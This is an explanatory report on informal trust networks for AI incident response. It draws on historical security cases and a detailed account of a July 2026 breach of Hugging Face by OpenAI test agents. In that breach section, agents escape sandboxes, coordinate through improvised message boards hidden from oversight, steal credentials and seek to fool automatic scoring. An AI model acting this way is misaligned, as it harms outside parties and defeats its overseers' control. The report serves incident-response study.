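# Informal trust networks for responding to frontier AI incidents

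## Frontier AI incidents and the people who must talk to each other

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI systems causes serious harm, acts outside the limits its developer set, or is stolen or misused. Near misses also count. In a theft, an intruder might copy a model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model behaves) from a company's servers and then run the model without the company's safeguards. In a case of misuse, a criminal might trick a model into helping attack a hospital's computers. An AI system can also act outside its limits with no criminal involved, as when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

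The people who could limit the damage from a frontier AI incident rarely all work for the same organisation. The company that built the model knows how it behaves, another company may own the machines it ran on, and a rival may have seen the same attack a week earlier. Some of these people may work for governments that distrust each other. They can go through official procedures or call someone they know. An informal trust network is a group of people in different organisations who share sensitive information and help each other because they know or vouch for one another, though no rule obliges them to. Computer security has relied on such networks since at least 1988.

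### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they meant the same thing. A brief from May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), pulls them apart. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the industry body through which several leading AI companies share safety and security information, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. It compares the activities on four points:

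| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, before a deadline | As the incident unfolds |
| Direction | Among all the participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | To learn together and prevent harm | To keep authorities aware and able to oversee | To contain the incident and repair the damage |
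| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

If a company discovers a new way of getting past its model's safeguards and tells its competitors so that they can check their own models, it is sharing information. If someone then uses the method to do serious harm and the law requires the company to notify a regulator, the notice is a report. Response is the work the company's engineers do meanwhile to cut off the attacker's access, find the cause, and restore the service.

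The distinction has practical consequences. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will tell competitors less about weaknesses if doing so triggers a legal duty to report them. A reporting duty also doesn't by itself create people who can act on the reports. The Forum wants reportable incidents defined narrowly and precisely, and near misses and odd signals shared through voluntary channels. Its members would have to file the reports, which gives them a reason to prefer narrow definitions, but the three-way distinction is valid whether or not one shares that preference.

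The Forum's brief lists lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors, government agencies and sector bodies as outsiders who might help with a response, but not competing AI companies. Yet in the incident that led to the first computer security response teams, nearly all the useful help came from peers at other sites.

A trust network can share information and respond to incidents, but it cannot handle reporting, which needs an authority to receive the reports. Its main advantages over a formal body are speed and candour. Members can call each other without clearing it with a legal department first, and they will tell a friend about an embarrassing security flaw that they would not describe in writing to a regulator. They also know things about each other that are not on any organisation chart, such as who can read the code and who will keep quiet. But no one in the network can order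 a machine taken offline or compel a company to answer. The group may dissolve when its members lose interest, and the public cannot check what it did or whom it left out.

### The Morris worm

At about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began spreading across the Internet. A worm is a program that runs on its own and spreads complete copies of itself to other machines. This one got into computers running certain versions of the UNIX operating system through flaws in sendmail, which handled mail, and fingerd, which answered queries about a machine's users. It also guessed passwords. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, found no code in it that would destroy data, but the worm infected the same machines again and again until they were too busy running copies of it to do anything else.

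Nobody knows exactly how many machines the worm infected. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford, 2003) gives 3,000 to 6,000, or 5 to 10 per cent of the Internet, though Spafford's earlier paper put the share below 5 per cent. According to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), the familiar figure of 6,000 arose when two officials at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) guessed on television that the worm had infected a tenth of MIT's own machines, and reporters applied that fraction to the whole Internet.

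No organisation had the job of dealing with this, and it was the people running the computers at universities and laboratories who did. CERIAS (2023), the security research centre at Purdue University, says only a few thousand people were then involved in administering the Internet's systems.

The best early warning came from Andy Sudduth at Harvard, whom Morris had phoned. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network specialists. It gave three steps for stopping the worm, one of which was to switch off or repair fingerd. But the worm had clogged the network, and the message sat in a queue until it was too late to matter. Eichin and Rochlis, who were in the MIT group fighting the worm, put the delay at 26 hours, with 20 at one relay machine and 6 more before the message reached MIT. The time stamps they print with it run from early Thursday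 to just before six on Saturday morning, which suggests a delay of about 50 hours.

Meanwhile, others had to find the fingerd hole for themselves. The University of California, Berkeley, sent out its first fix shortly before six on Thursday morning, but it dealt mainly with sendmail. A Berkeley programmer worked out the fingerd attack around eight and mailed his colleagues, who did not read the message for more than twelve hours. Two people at Purdue worked it out that evening, but a mail fault kept their explanation from leaving the campus. Berkeley's patch for fingerd went out the same evening, arrived garbled, and did not reach many sites until the next day. Spafford, who was at Purdue, reconstructed most of this sequence from his own mail and other people's. His warning, sent at 8:18 in the morning, did not reach the University of Maryland until nine at night.

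Sites that disconnected from the network for safety made matters worse because they also cut themselves off from the fixes. At MIT's Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais shut off outside mail and left users a notice saying it would stay off until someone figured out how to kill the worm and how to tell everyone the method without using email.

The channel that worked began with Spafford, who had forwarded Berkeley's first fix to more than 30 administrators he could reach. They traded findings all day, and on Thursday evening he turned the group into a mailing list called phage, which grew to over 300 recipients. Eichin and Rochlis found the list invaluable because it included many of the right people and kept running in near real time through the outages. MIT and Berkeley also talked by phone. By Friday morning both had taken the worm's code apart, duplicating much of each other's work, and by Friday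 evening the worm was mostly gone.

Coordinating by phone also had a weakness, because much of the trust was between particular people and little of it extended to their colleagues. When the MIT group called Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, the people they knew had gone to bed, and the man who answered thought the callers might be the attacker. They offered a number he could look up in the network's official directory and call back, but he never called. The two groups did eventually exchange code.

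Those outside the circle fared badly. Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, had no UNIX expert on site and did not get the first patch until Thursday evening. Most of what its staff heard was wrong. They received conflicting fixes and could not tell who had written them or whether they were safe, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). Even insiders did not always share. On Thursday afternoon Spafford warned that machines with the sendmail patch were catching the worm again, something that, by his account, people at Berkeley and MIT had known for over twelve hours without publicising it. (Eichin and Rochlis date MIT's discovery to about six that evening, so he may be unfair to MIT.)

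The phage list also had no settled rules about who belonged. Chaudhary (2019), in *Coordinating Across Chaos*, studied its archive and found that members argued over whether a list thrown together in an emergency was secure enough for technical details, and decided not to admit a *New York Times* reporter. By the end of the year the list was winding down.

### From a mailing list to CERT and FIRST

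On 8 November the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), a US government body, gathered more than 75 researchers and administrators to review what had happened. They agreed on eleven recommendations, including that the government should set up a coordination centre reachable at all hours and keep a response team with the right skills on call. It should also stay on good terms with what the NCSC called the "old boy network" of computer scientists, because they, rather than government staff, had beaten the worm. Eichin and Rochlis, who attended, thought the recommendations sounded fine but doubted they would work.

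The Center soon used its authority without much judgement. When someone at Purdue made a disassembled copy of the worm available to phage, the Center's officials rang several people at the university, the matter reached its president, and Purdue deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis could not see the point, since any infected site could have produced the same thing with little effort. They give the researchers' side of the story, but they were well placed to judge the technical question.

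On 29 November an intruder entered a machine on MILNET, the military part of the network, and the authorities cut MILNET's links to the research network. The Defense Communications Agency called the disconnection a "test", which fed two days of rumour. Spafford credits this episode, coming so soon after the worm, with prompting the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff became the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC. Teams of this type are now generally called computer security incident response teams, or CSIRTs.

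CERT/CC mostly coordinated the old network rather than replacing it. Pethia and van Wyk's *Computer Emergency Response*, written from inside CERT/CC around 1990, describes a small staff with a telephone hotline that someone always answered, hundreds of volunteer experts to call on, and a list of contacts among vendors, police and network operators that needed constant upkeep. The staff kept records of incidents and weaknesses on a computer with no network connection. Pethia and van Wyk also thought that no single team could serve everybody, since methods that suited researchers would fail with soldiers or bankers. Other teams did appear, including one at the US Department of Energy. Spafford had worried that separate teams might become rivals and find it hard to act together.

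The next big worm tested that in October 1989, when a program called WANK, for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", spread through SPAN, a NASA network that reached several countries and used different software from the machines Morris had hit. SPAN's operators alerted CERT on 16 October, and the team published an advisory the next day, CERT's *"WANK" Worm On SPAN Network* (1989). The Energy Department's team was issuing its own bulletins on the worm. CIAC's *Tools available to check the spread of the "WANK" Worm* (1989) put the number of infected systems at 60 to 70 on 20 October, whereas Pethia and van Wyk later wrote of hundreds. The worm got in through weaknesses that administrators should have fixed after a similar attack the previous December.

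Several formal response teams now existed, but differences in language, time zone and conventions made it hard for them to work together. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) says in its own history that it was founded in 1990 for this reason. Ten of its eleven initial members were American and the other was French. FIRST's *Operational Framework* (1992) describes a voluntary network of teams that is not a legal entity and whose participants cover their own costs. To join this informal network, a team needed a nomination from an existing member, and whoever supplied a piece of information decided how widely it could be shared.

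No one knew how well these arrangements would cope with another Morris worm. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) warned that none of the new American teams had yet faced an emergency on that scale.

### A line that stays up

The plainest lesson of 1988 is that responders need what is now called an out-of-band channel, a means of communication that does not depend on the systems caught up in the incident. The responders that year sent their fixes over the network the worm was attacking, and those at the post-mortem saw that they would have had no way to coordinate if the network had gone down completely. They proposed a bank of telephone lines to play recorded bulletins and distribute patches. Spafford also called for better ways to pass information outside the network before the next crisis. An AI company would need such a channel if an intruder, or its own model, might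 be reading its email and internal chat. The pre-dawn call to Berkeley suggests that the people at each end also need a way, agreed beforehand, to prove who they are.

The parallel with AI is limited because the people on phage mostly worked for universities and public laboratories and had little to lose by helping each other. Today's AI developers are in a position more like that of the companies that sold the affected computers, and Eichin and Rochlis remarked on those companies' absence from the post-mortem. The response to the Morris worm therefore cannot show whether employees of competing firms will be as open as the administrators of 1988.

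The stakes are higher still between rival governments, and diplomats have their own versions of these arrangements. A back-channel is private contact between governments that bypasses their normal diplomatic process. A hotline is an official communication link that governments have agreed on and keep ready for crises. In Track 2 talks, experts from rival countries meet without formally speaking for their governments.

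## Who contacted whom in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face removed the agents within days, but for another week neither company realised whose they were. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked how this differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped from the lab. One difference is that Morris knew what he had done and phoned a friend the same night, whereas nobody at OpenAI knew at first that there was anything to report.

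Most of the record of who contacted whom comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face themselves. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. But their agreed scope covered only the agents' behaviour, not how OpenAI detected and investigated the attack, so they can't confirm OpenAI's account of either.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

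OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the trouble started in training runs on 12 May, when an agent that was missing a file left a note on an internal server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, so the server became a message board. Around 26 May, when agents first used the server to reach the internet, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access.

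By late June the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in sealed-off computing environments, called sandboxes, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's trials, some of which are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

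On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents had improvised a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders looking into the outage on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the holes it had found, and on 6 July reported the main flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and restarted the tests on 7 July.

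OpenAI concedes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or what it meant that agents were talking to each other. Its responders had found the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. This warning was held up within a single company, whereas the best warning in 1988 was delayed in a queue between Harvard and MIT.

### The intrusion, 8 to 13 July

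The agents got back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC) by exploiting further flaws in the server that supplied them with software packages. They had a new message board by that afternoon.

The attack on Hugging Face began on either 9 or 11 July, depending on which actions are counted. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The earliest took place outside Hugging Face's systems, including on a sandbox that someone had rented from the cloud company Modal and that the agents took over as a base. Fortune (2026) also dates the hack to 9 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own systems to 11 to 13 July, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the same dates in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). According to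 OpenAI's log, the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were doing. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both said that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. I think the two explanations differ in substance, not just wording,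 and Wijk and colleagues had read the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face had not.

The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read in full, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. It was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public, although the researchers say where redactions affected their conclusions.

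Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and contacted Modal to get them removed from the rented sandbox. This seems to have been the first contact between companies about the intrusion itself. It was fairly easy to make because Hugging Face could see where the attack was coming from.

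It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says "earlier this week", which would normally mean the 13th or perhaps the 12th. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to the 11th. Both could be right, because several security tools raised signals during the attack but nobody gave them enough weight or put them together, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the later reconstruction by the IT firm noze. Hugging Face has since promised that a serious alert will page someone within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend probably contributed to the delay.

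### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face said in its notice of 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, that it did not know which model was behind it, and that it had reported the breach to law enforcement. Reuters' sources say the FBI was among those alerted.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July, which is probably right because the report is later and more detailed.

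At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity on the company's research systems. Agents were breaking further into those systems, though OpenAI says this did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs that afternoon, still without suspecting a connection to the attack.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stashed in somebody else's account at an outside storage service. It asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It added that its investigators had also found the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server, so the two companies had been investigating the same attack.

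OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, in a statement that credited its own security team with discovering the activity (OpenAI, 2026). That is fair about the activity on OpenAI's systems, but by the company's later account, it established what the agents had done outside them only through the exchange with Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the companies' first public accounts also differed on how the agents had got in. OpenAI stressed stolen credentials, while Hugging Face stressed a malicious dataset. The fuller reports include both.

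The delays look like this, counted in calendar days from the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction and from the first loss of data from its servers:

| Event | Date in July | Days after 9 July | Days after 11 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face detects the intrusion | 11 to 13 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Hugging Face locks the agents out | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Hugging Face tells the public | 16 | 7 | 5 |
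| OpenAI asks about its own data | 17 (Willison: 16) | 8 | 6 |
| An alert starts OpenAI's investigation | 19 | 10 | 8 |
| The companies connect the two cases | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| OpenAI tells the public | 21 | 12 | 10 |

The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline end in the week of the public announcement. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on July 20, after nine days. The attack had already ended for seven of those days.

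### The models that would not help

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models through their makers' paid services. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus both refused.

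Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Beijing company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider can block a request. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that proper decoding revealed.

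The Record questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not turned to an open-weight model. That may overstate the model's role, since OpenAI found the credentials through its own investigation. But the match on 20 July depended on Hugging Face knowing which credentials it had lost and where the attackers kept their files. The company has not said how much of this it learned by using GLM-5.2.

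The safeguards addressed a real problem, since a criminal could paste in the same logs and claim to be the victim. The model companies needed a way to know beforehand who the people at Hugging Face were. OpenAI already had a programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions, and it brought Hugging Face in after the breach. Safeguards also interfered with the METR team's analysis inside OpenAI, until OpenAI gave the team a version of the model without the safeguards. METR could get the problem fixed because it had OpenAI's staff at hand, whereas Hugging Face was working through a paid service in the middle of an emergency.

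### What each company could see

Hugging Face could see what the attackers did but not who had started them, though there were clues. Wijk and colleagues found that on 10 July Hugging Face turned away some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. The evidence also contained OpenAI's server name, but Hugging Face has not said when its investigators noticed it. OpenAI was a customer, so its traffic would not necessarily have looked suspicious.

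OpenAI's own machines held records of nearly the whole breach. At 05:04 on 11 July, less than half an hour after Hugging Face's servers first leaked data, working Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board. After Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, one of them posted that a Hugging Face credential had stopped working. OpenAI's staff learned much the same thing a week later by asking Hugging Face.

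Other companies had less of the evidence. JFrog knew from 6 July that agents had exploited its software once, but the agents then used different flaws. Modal could have seen unusual activity in one customer's sandbox but would have had no reason to link it to OpenAI. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and that it was notifying the service owners directly.

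### What a trusted contact could have changed

An informal network could probably have done very little before 11 July. It can only pass on what its members know, and the people at OpenAI who had seen the message board had not got the point across to their own leaders. Better monitoring might have prevented the breach. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to watch its models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, which means by the early hours of 10 July. This is the company's own test of its tool, run with hindsight. Somebody also has to act on the page, and on 27 June the people who got the alert let the run continue.

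After 13 July, Hugging Face might have saved most of a week if it had been able to send the suspicious server names and the storage account to security staff at the main AI companies as soon as it had them. Someone at OpenAI could have recognised the company's server that same day.

A smaller improvement would not have required a new network. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking about its own data. If their investigators had compared evidence then, they might have made the connection three days sooner. On 19 July, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. OpenAI would very likely have stopped the tests before then if it had known what the agents had already done.

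In the week after 13 July, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, so any AI company it confided in might have been the source. It would have needed to trust particular people there not to bury the evidence or call their lawyers first. OpenAI is also an American company that Hugging Face could easily reach. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The friendly exchange about passwords on 20 July seems unlikely in that case.

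Other AI companies might also have had useful information for OpenAI. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had seen agents escape sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues also mention improvised message boards among other companies' agents. A responder who had heard about such incidents from a counterpart at another company might have taken the 27 June alert more seriously, though the responder's own colleagues had seen a message board a month earlier and that had not been enough to prompt more concern.

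## How members are chosen and vouched for

In the week after 13 July, Hugging Face could have used a contact at each AI company who would check a server name and keep the matter confidential. Closed groups of computer-security specialists choose such people mainly by vouching, in which a member personally states that a candidate deserves trust before the group admits them. The member has to vouch for the candidate's ability as well as their honesty, because a warning does little good if the recipient can't act on it.

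### Admission step by step

Ops-Trust, one of these groups, built a website to manage its members, and the site grew into Trident, software that any group can install. *Trust Groups and Trident*, part of the unofficial Trident User Manual, describes how groups usually manage without it. Someone starts a mailing list, members suggest names, a few people reply, and the leader decides. When members want a contact list, the leader emails an encrypted spreadsheet and then sends the password in a second, unencrypted email. The account is partly a joke, but its author has belonged to closed security groups since the late 1990s and insists that all of this happens.

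Trident turns admission into a fixed procedure:

1. A member or administrator nominates the candidate, supplies an email address and records a first vouch.
2. Trident notifies the other members, who can add their own vouches. Anyone with doubts can tell an administrator privately.
3. When the candidate has enough vouches, Trident marks them as approved and prepares a password for them.
4. The newcomer fills in a profile, uploads a key for encrypted email and vouches for some of the existing members.
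5. The account becomes active and the group's email starts to arrive.

The fourth step, which comes just after the newcomer is admitted, is meant to make trust mutual. It also shows whom the newcomer really knows. Members who stop taking part go idle. Administrators can block a member after a serious breach of trust; the manual's example is an arrest on suspicion of a crime.

Each group sets the number of vouches a newcomer must receive and give. The sample settings in the Trident User Manual's *Trust Group Administration* put both minimums at zero, so a group that never changed them would apparently need only the nomination. The sample settings also put the inactivity limit at 4,320 hours (180 days) but leave time-outs switched off.

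After admission, the nominator also helps the member recover a lost password. Trident emails half of a recovery code to each of them, and the nominator passes the second half to the member by phone or another secure route. A thief who has broken into the member's mailbox gets only one half, and a nominator who knows the member's voice may notice that something is wrong. When MIT's programmers phoned Berkeley before dawn in 1988, nobody who knew them was awake to recognize their voices.

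Letting members object privately makes it easier for them to speak up about a colleague or competitor, but it also lets someone with a grudge block a candidate. *Secrecy versus Openness* (Schmidt, 2014), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with responders, describes a practice that seems worth copying. A group called YASML shows candidates the objections with the names removed and lets them answer.

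Vouching also puts the voucher at risk. According to Schmidt, people who vouch for a newcomer remain responsible for them, and may lose the group's trust too if the newcomer turns out badly. Mathew, in *Cooperation and Learning in Information Security*, quotes a practitioner who expected a group to expel a leaker and potentially whoever had referred them. This risk gives members good reason to vouch only for people they know well, but it may also tempt them to stay quiet when a friend they brought in makes a mistake.

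### Operators who could find each other

In 2002, engineers who handled security at Internet providers could not find their counterparts at directly connected networks, and knew nobody at the big Asian providers. Kaeo says in *Inter Network Cooperation* that several of them created NSP-SEC, a closed mailing list, to fix this. Members must be able to change the settings of a router (a machine that directs traffic) in a provider's backbone, tell someone else to do so, offer the group a service, or write guidance for it. Being a "security guru" or working for a government does not qualify anyone. The list also excludes people who read the warnings but never act on them. At an AI company, the equivalent of controlling a router might be the power to stop a test run or cancel a stolen key.

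When the Slammer worm spread in 2003, the providers noticed it first because their circuits filled up. By Kaeo's account, NSP-SEC was the first to report the worm, its members worked out how to contain it, and the CERT and FIRST teams got their alert from the list. Kaeo wanted organisations to take part in groups like this, and so is unlikely to have dwelt on failures in the slides.

NSP-SEC expects surprising loyalty from its members. One operator told Schmidt that members must be able to ask a competitor to take a machine offline and know that the competitor will do it without further evidence or argument. They also must not share what they learn with their own employers unless the sender agrees. An AI company seems unlikely to accept this for anything that involves its models, though it might for stolen passwords and server names.

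INOC-DBA deals with the narrower problem of getting the right person on the phone. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit organisation that supports network operators, has run it since 2002 with help from Cisco, according to the non-profit's *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone Q&A*. Each large network on the Internet has an identifying number. An engineer who sees an attack coming from a network dials its number, and every INOC-DBA phone in that organisation rings. Adding an extension reaches a particular person. Calls from the public telephone system can't get in, so whoever picks up knows the caller is a member.

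Having a network number therefore largely takes the place of being vouched for. When someone objected that getting one proved little about a person's competence, Vest (2006), in *Anyone heard of INOC-DBA?*, replied for Packet Clearing House that if that were true, no amount of communication would save anybody. Ashworth (2015), in *Do you have INOC-DBA set up?*, argued more convincingly that so few entries change that people can set them up by hand and check identities as they do so.

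The phones send their calls over the Internet, so INOC-DBA is not fully out-of-band. It would keep working if an intruder took over a company's email, but perhaps not during an attack that overwhelmed the company's connection. Money was also a problem. In 2015 Packet Clearing House said it had replaced the underlying systems three times with only intermittent grants, and according to WordDisk's *INOC-DBA*, Brazil's national response team took over the administration that year.

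### Estonia, April and May 2007

Attackers began targeting Estonian websites late on 26 April 2007, during riots over the government's plan to move the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn. *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, lists parliament, almost every ministry, banks and news organisations among the targets. Russia's government has always denied supporting the attackers. Most of the damage came from distributed denial of service, in which many hijacked computers send a website so much traffic that it cannot answer real visitors. Some government sites received 100 to 1,000 times their normal load. Woodcock (2007), writing to a network operators' mailing list, put the attack at 4 million packets of data per second.

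Estonia's domestic network was already in place when the attacks came. Security officers at rival banks had been exchanging warnings since the late 1990s, at first against the rules. Internet providers, telephone companies and energy firms joined them in the early 2000s, and the group lobbied for a national response team. According to *CERT-EE*, published by Estonia's information-systems authority (RIA), the team began work on 1 January 2006 under Hillar Aarelaid. Members knew each other from guarding Internet elections together and from long evenings of sauna and beer. During the attacks they added servers, filtered traffic and blocked some visitors from abroad.

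But the best place to stop a flood of traffic is near its sources, and those were in foreign networks. The international security groups had seen calls on Russian-language forums for an attack before it began. According to Schmidt, they and the Estonians still took about three weeks to make direct contact, partly because neither side knew the other existed.

In January, Aarelaid had emailed to ask if he could attend a closed meeting of security operators that Microsoft was hosting in Seattle. The member who got the email associated Estonia with cybercrime and thought a criminal might be playing a joke, but brought him anyway. There Aarelaid met someone who would attend a conference in Tallinn in May. An operators' group was still vetting him when the attacks started.

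He flew to Prague for a meeting of European response teams on 3 and 4 May and briefed a closed session, although his own team had not finished the accreditation process. On 7 May RIPE, which manages Internet addresses in Europe and neighbouring regions, opened a long-planned meeting in Tallinn. Aarelaid rang his acquaintance from Seattle and asked for introductions. The acquaintance introduced him to two people with key roles among network operators. After meeting the Estonians, the visitors judged them trustworthy. A few Estonians could then send requests for help to NSP-SEC and similar lists.

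The requests contained the addresses of attacking machines. Estonian organisations reported suspicious addresses to CERT-EE, which combined them into lists, and Finland's national team sent the lists abroad. When the Finns came under attack, CERT-EE took over their scripts and sent the lists itself. Operators in other countries then helped stop the attack traffic leaving their networks for Estonia.

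A provider often can't tell an attack from the traffic generated by a successful advertising campaign, so the victim or its response team also has to describe what the bad packets look like. Woodcock told Schmidt that a provider would pass the description on because attack traffic takes up room on its network and nobody pays for it, so the provider and its neighbours save money by dropping the packets earlier.

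The Estonians expected the worst attack at 11 p.m. on 8 May, when Victory Day would begin in Moscow. Several of them gathered at CERT-EE's office, joined by visitors from the RIPE meeting. The attack came, and one participant remembered that after the first moments "it was all routine". By mid-May the attacks had faded.

It's hard to say how much the introductions contributed, because the Estonians had also increased their capacity and the attackers may have lost interest. Schmidt also relies heavily on participants' memories, since the responders stopped requiring formal incident reports during the attacks. It's clearer that access to the operators' lists came about ten days into the attacks, and that it would have taken longer if two useful conferences had not fallen within five days of each other.

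### What security staff told Mathew and Cheshire

Ashwin Mathew and Coye Cheshire studied how security staff cooperate, using ethnography (close study of people at work), interviews and a survey. The survey asked how important various channels were for learning about new attacks and defences, and how willing respondents were to share information through each. *How Can We Trust?*, Mathew's 2018 summary for EDUCAUSE, reports that respondents rated colleagues in their own organisation and trusted peers elsewhere highest by far. They rated ISACs, the bodies through which an industry exchanges warnings, and computer emergency response teams (CERTs) lower, but still considered them important. They were also more willing to share in closed online channels and at invitation-only conferences than in open ones. The summary gives neither the scores nor the number of respondents.

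The interviews help explain the ranking. One practitioner in Mathew's slides said the most effective measure had been to have someone vouch for each individual, with individuals taking part instead of teams. Another would share what really mattered only if they personally knew everyone who would read it. An institution can confirm that a response team exists and has proper procedures, but a member learns little from that about whether the person reading a message will forward it.

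In their abstract *Trust, Cooperation, and Learning in Information Security*, Mathew and Cheshire conclude that institutions can provide the foundations for personal trust, but that neither can substitute for the other. Estonia needed both. Established bodies organised the meetings in Prague and Tallinn, but Aarelaid still needed someone there to introduce him. Once he had the contacts, a national team had to collect the addresses and keep the lists circulating. FIRST seems to understand this well. Someone who helped organise its conferences told Schmidt that they looked for hotels with lots of chairs, so that two to four people could sit down together and work on a problem.

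Mathew and Cheshire (2017) argue in *Risky Business* that the people who run networks still need to trust one another even when they have technical safeguards. Their argument draws on routine problems, including spam and the hijacking of Internet addresses.

### Why size matters

Each person in a group of *n* people can pair up with *n* − 1 others. Because *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, the group has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Fifteen people form 105 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. Each new member adds one pair with every existing member, so the sixteenth adds 15 pairs and the 101st adds 100.

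The number of vouches grows in proportion to membership, while the number of pairs of members grows roughly with its square, so vouching can't keep up. The table below assumes that each member has two vouches and a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking something, independently of the others. Both figures are invented for illustration.

| Members | Pairs | Largest share of pairs with a vouch | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
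| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 105 | 29% | 14% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4% | 63% |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.8% | 99% |

The Trident User Manual reports that at least two interviewees at a 2015 workshop on responding to attacks across the Internet said trust within a group noticeably declines at about 100 members. Ops-Trust has many times that number, according to the manual, so the limit is a rule of thumb that a group can exceed and still survive.

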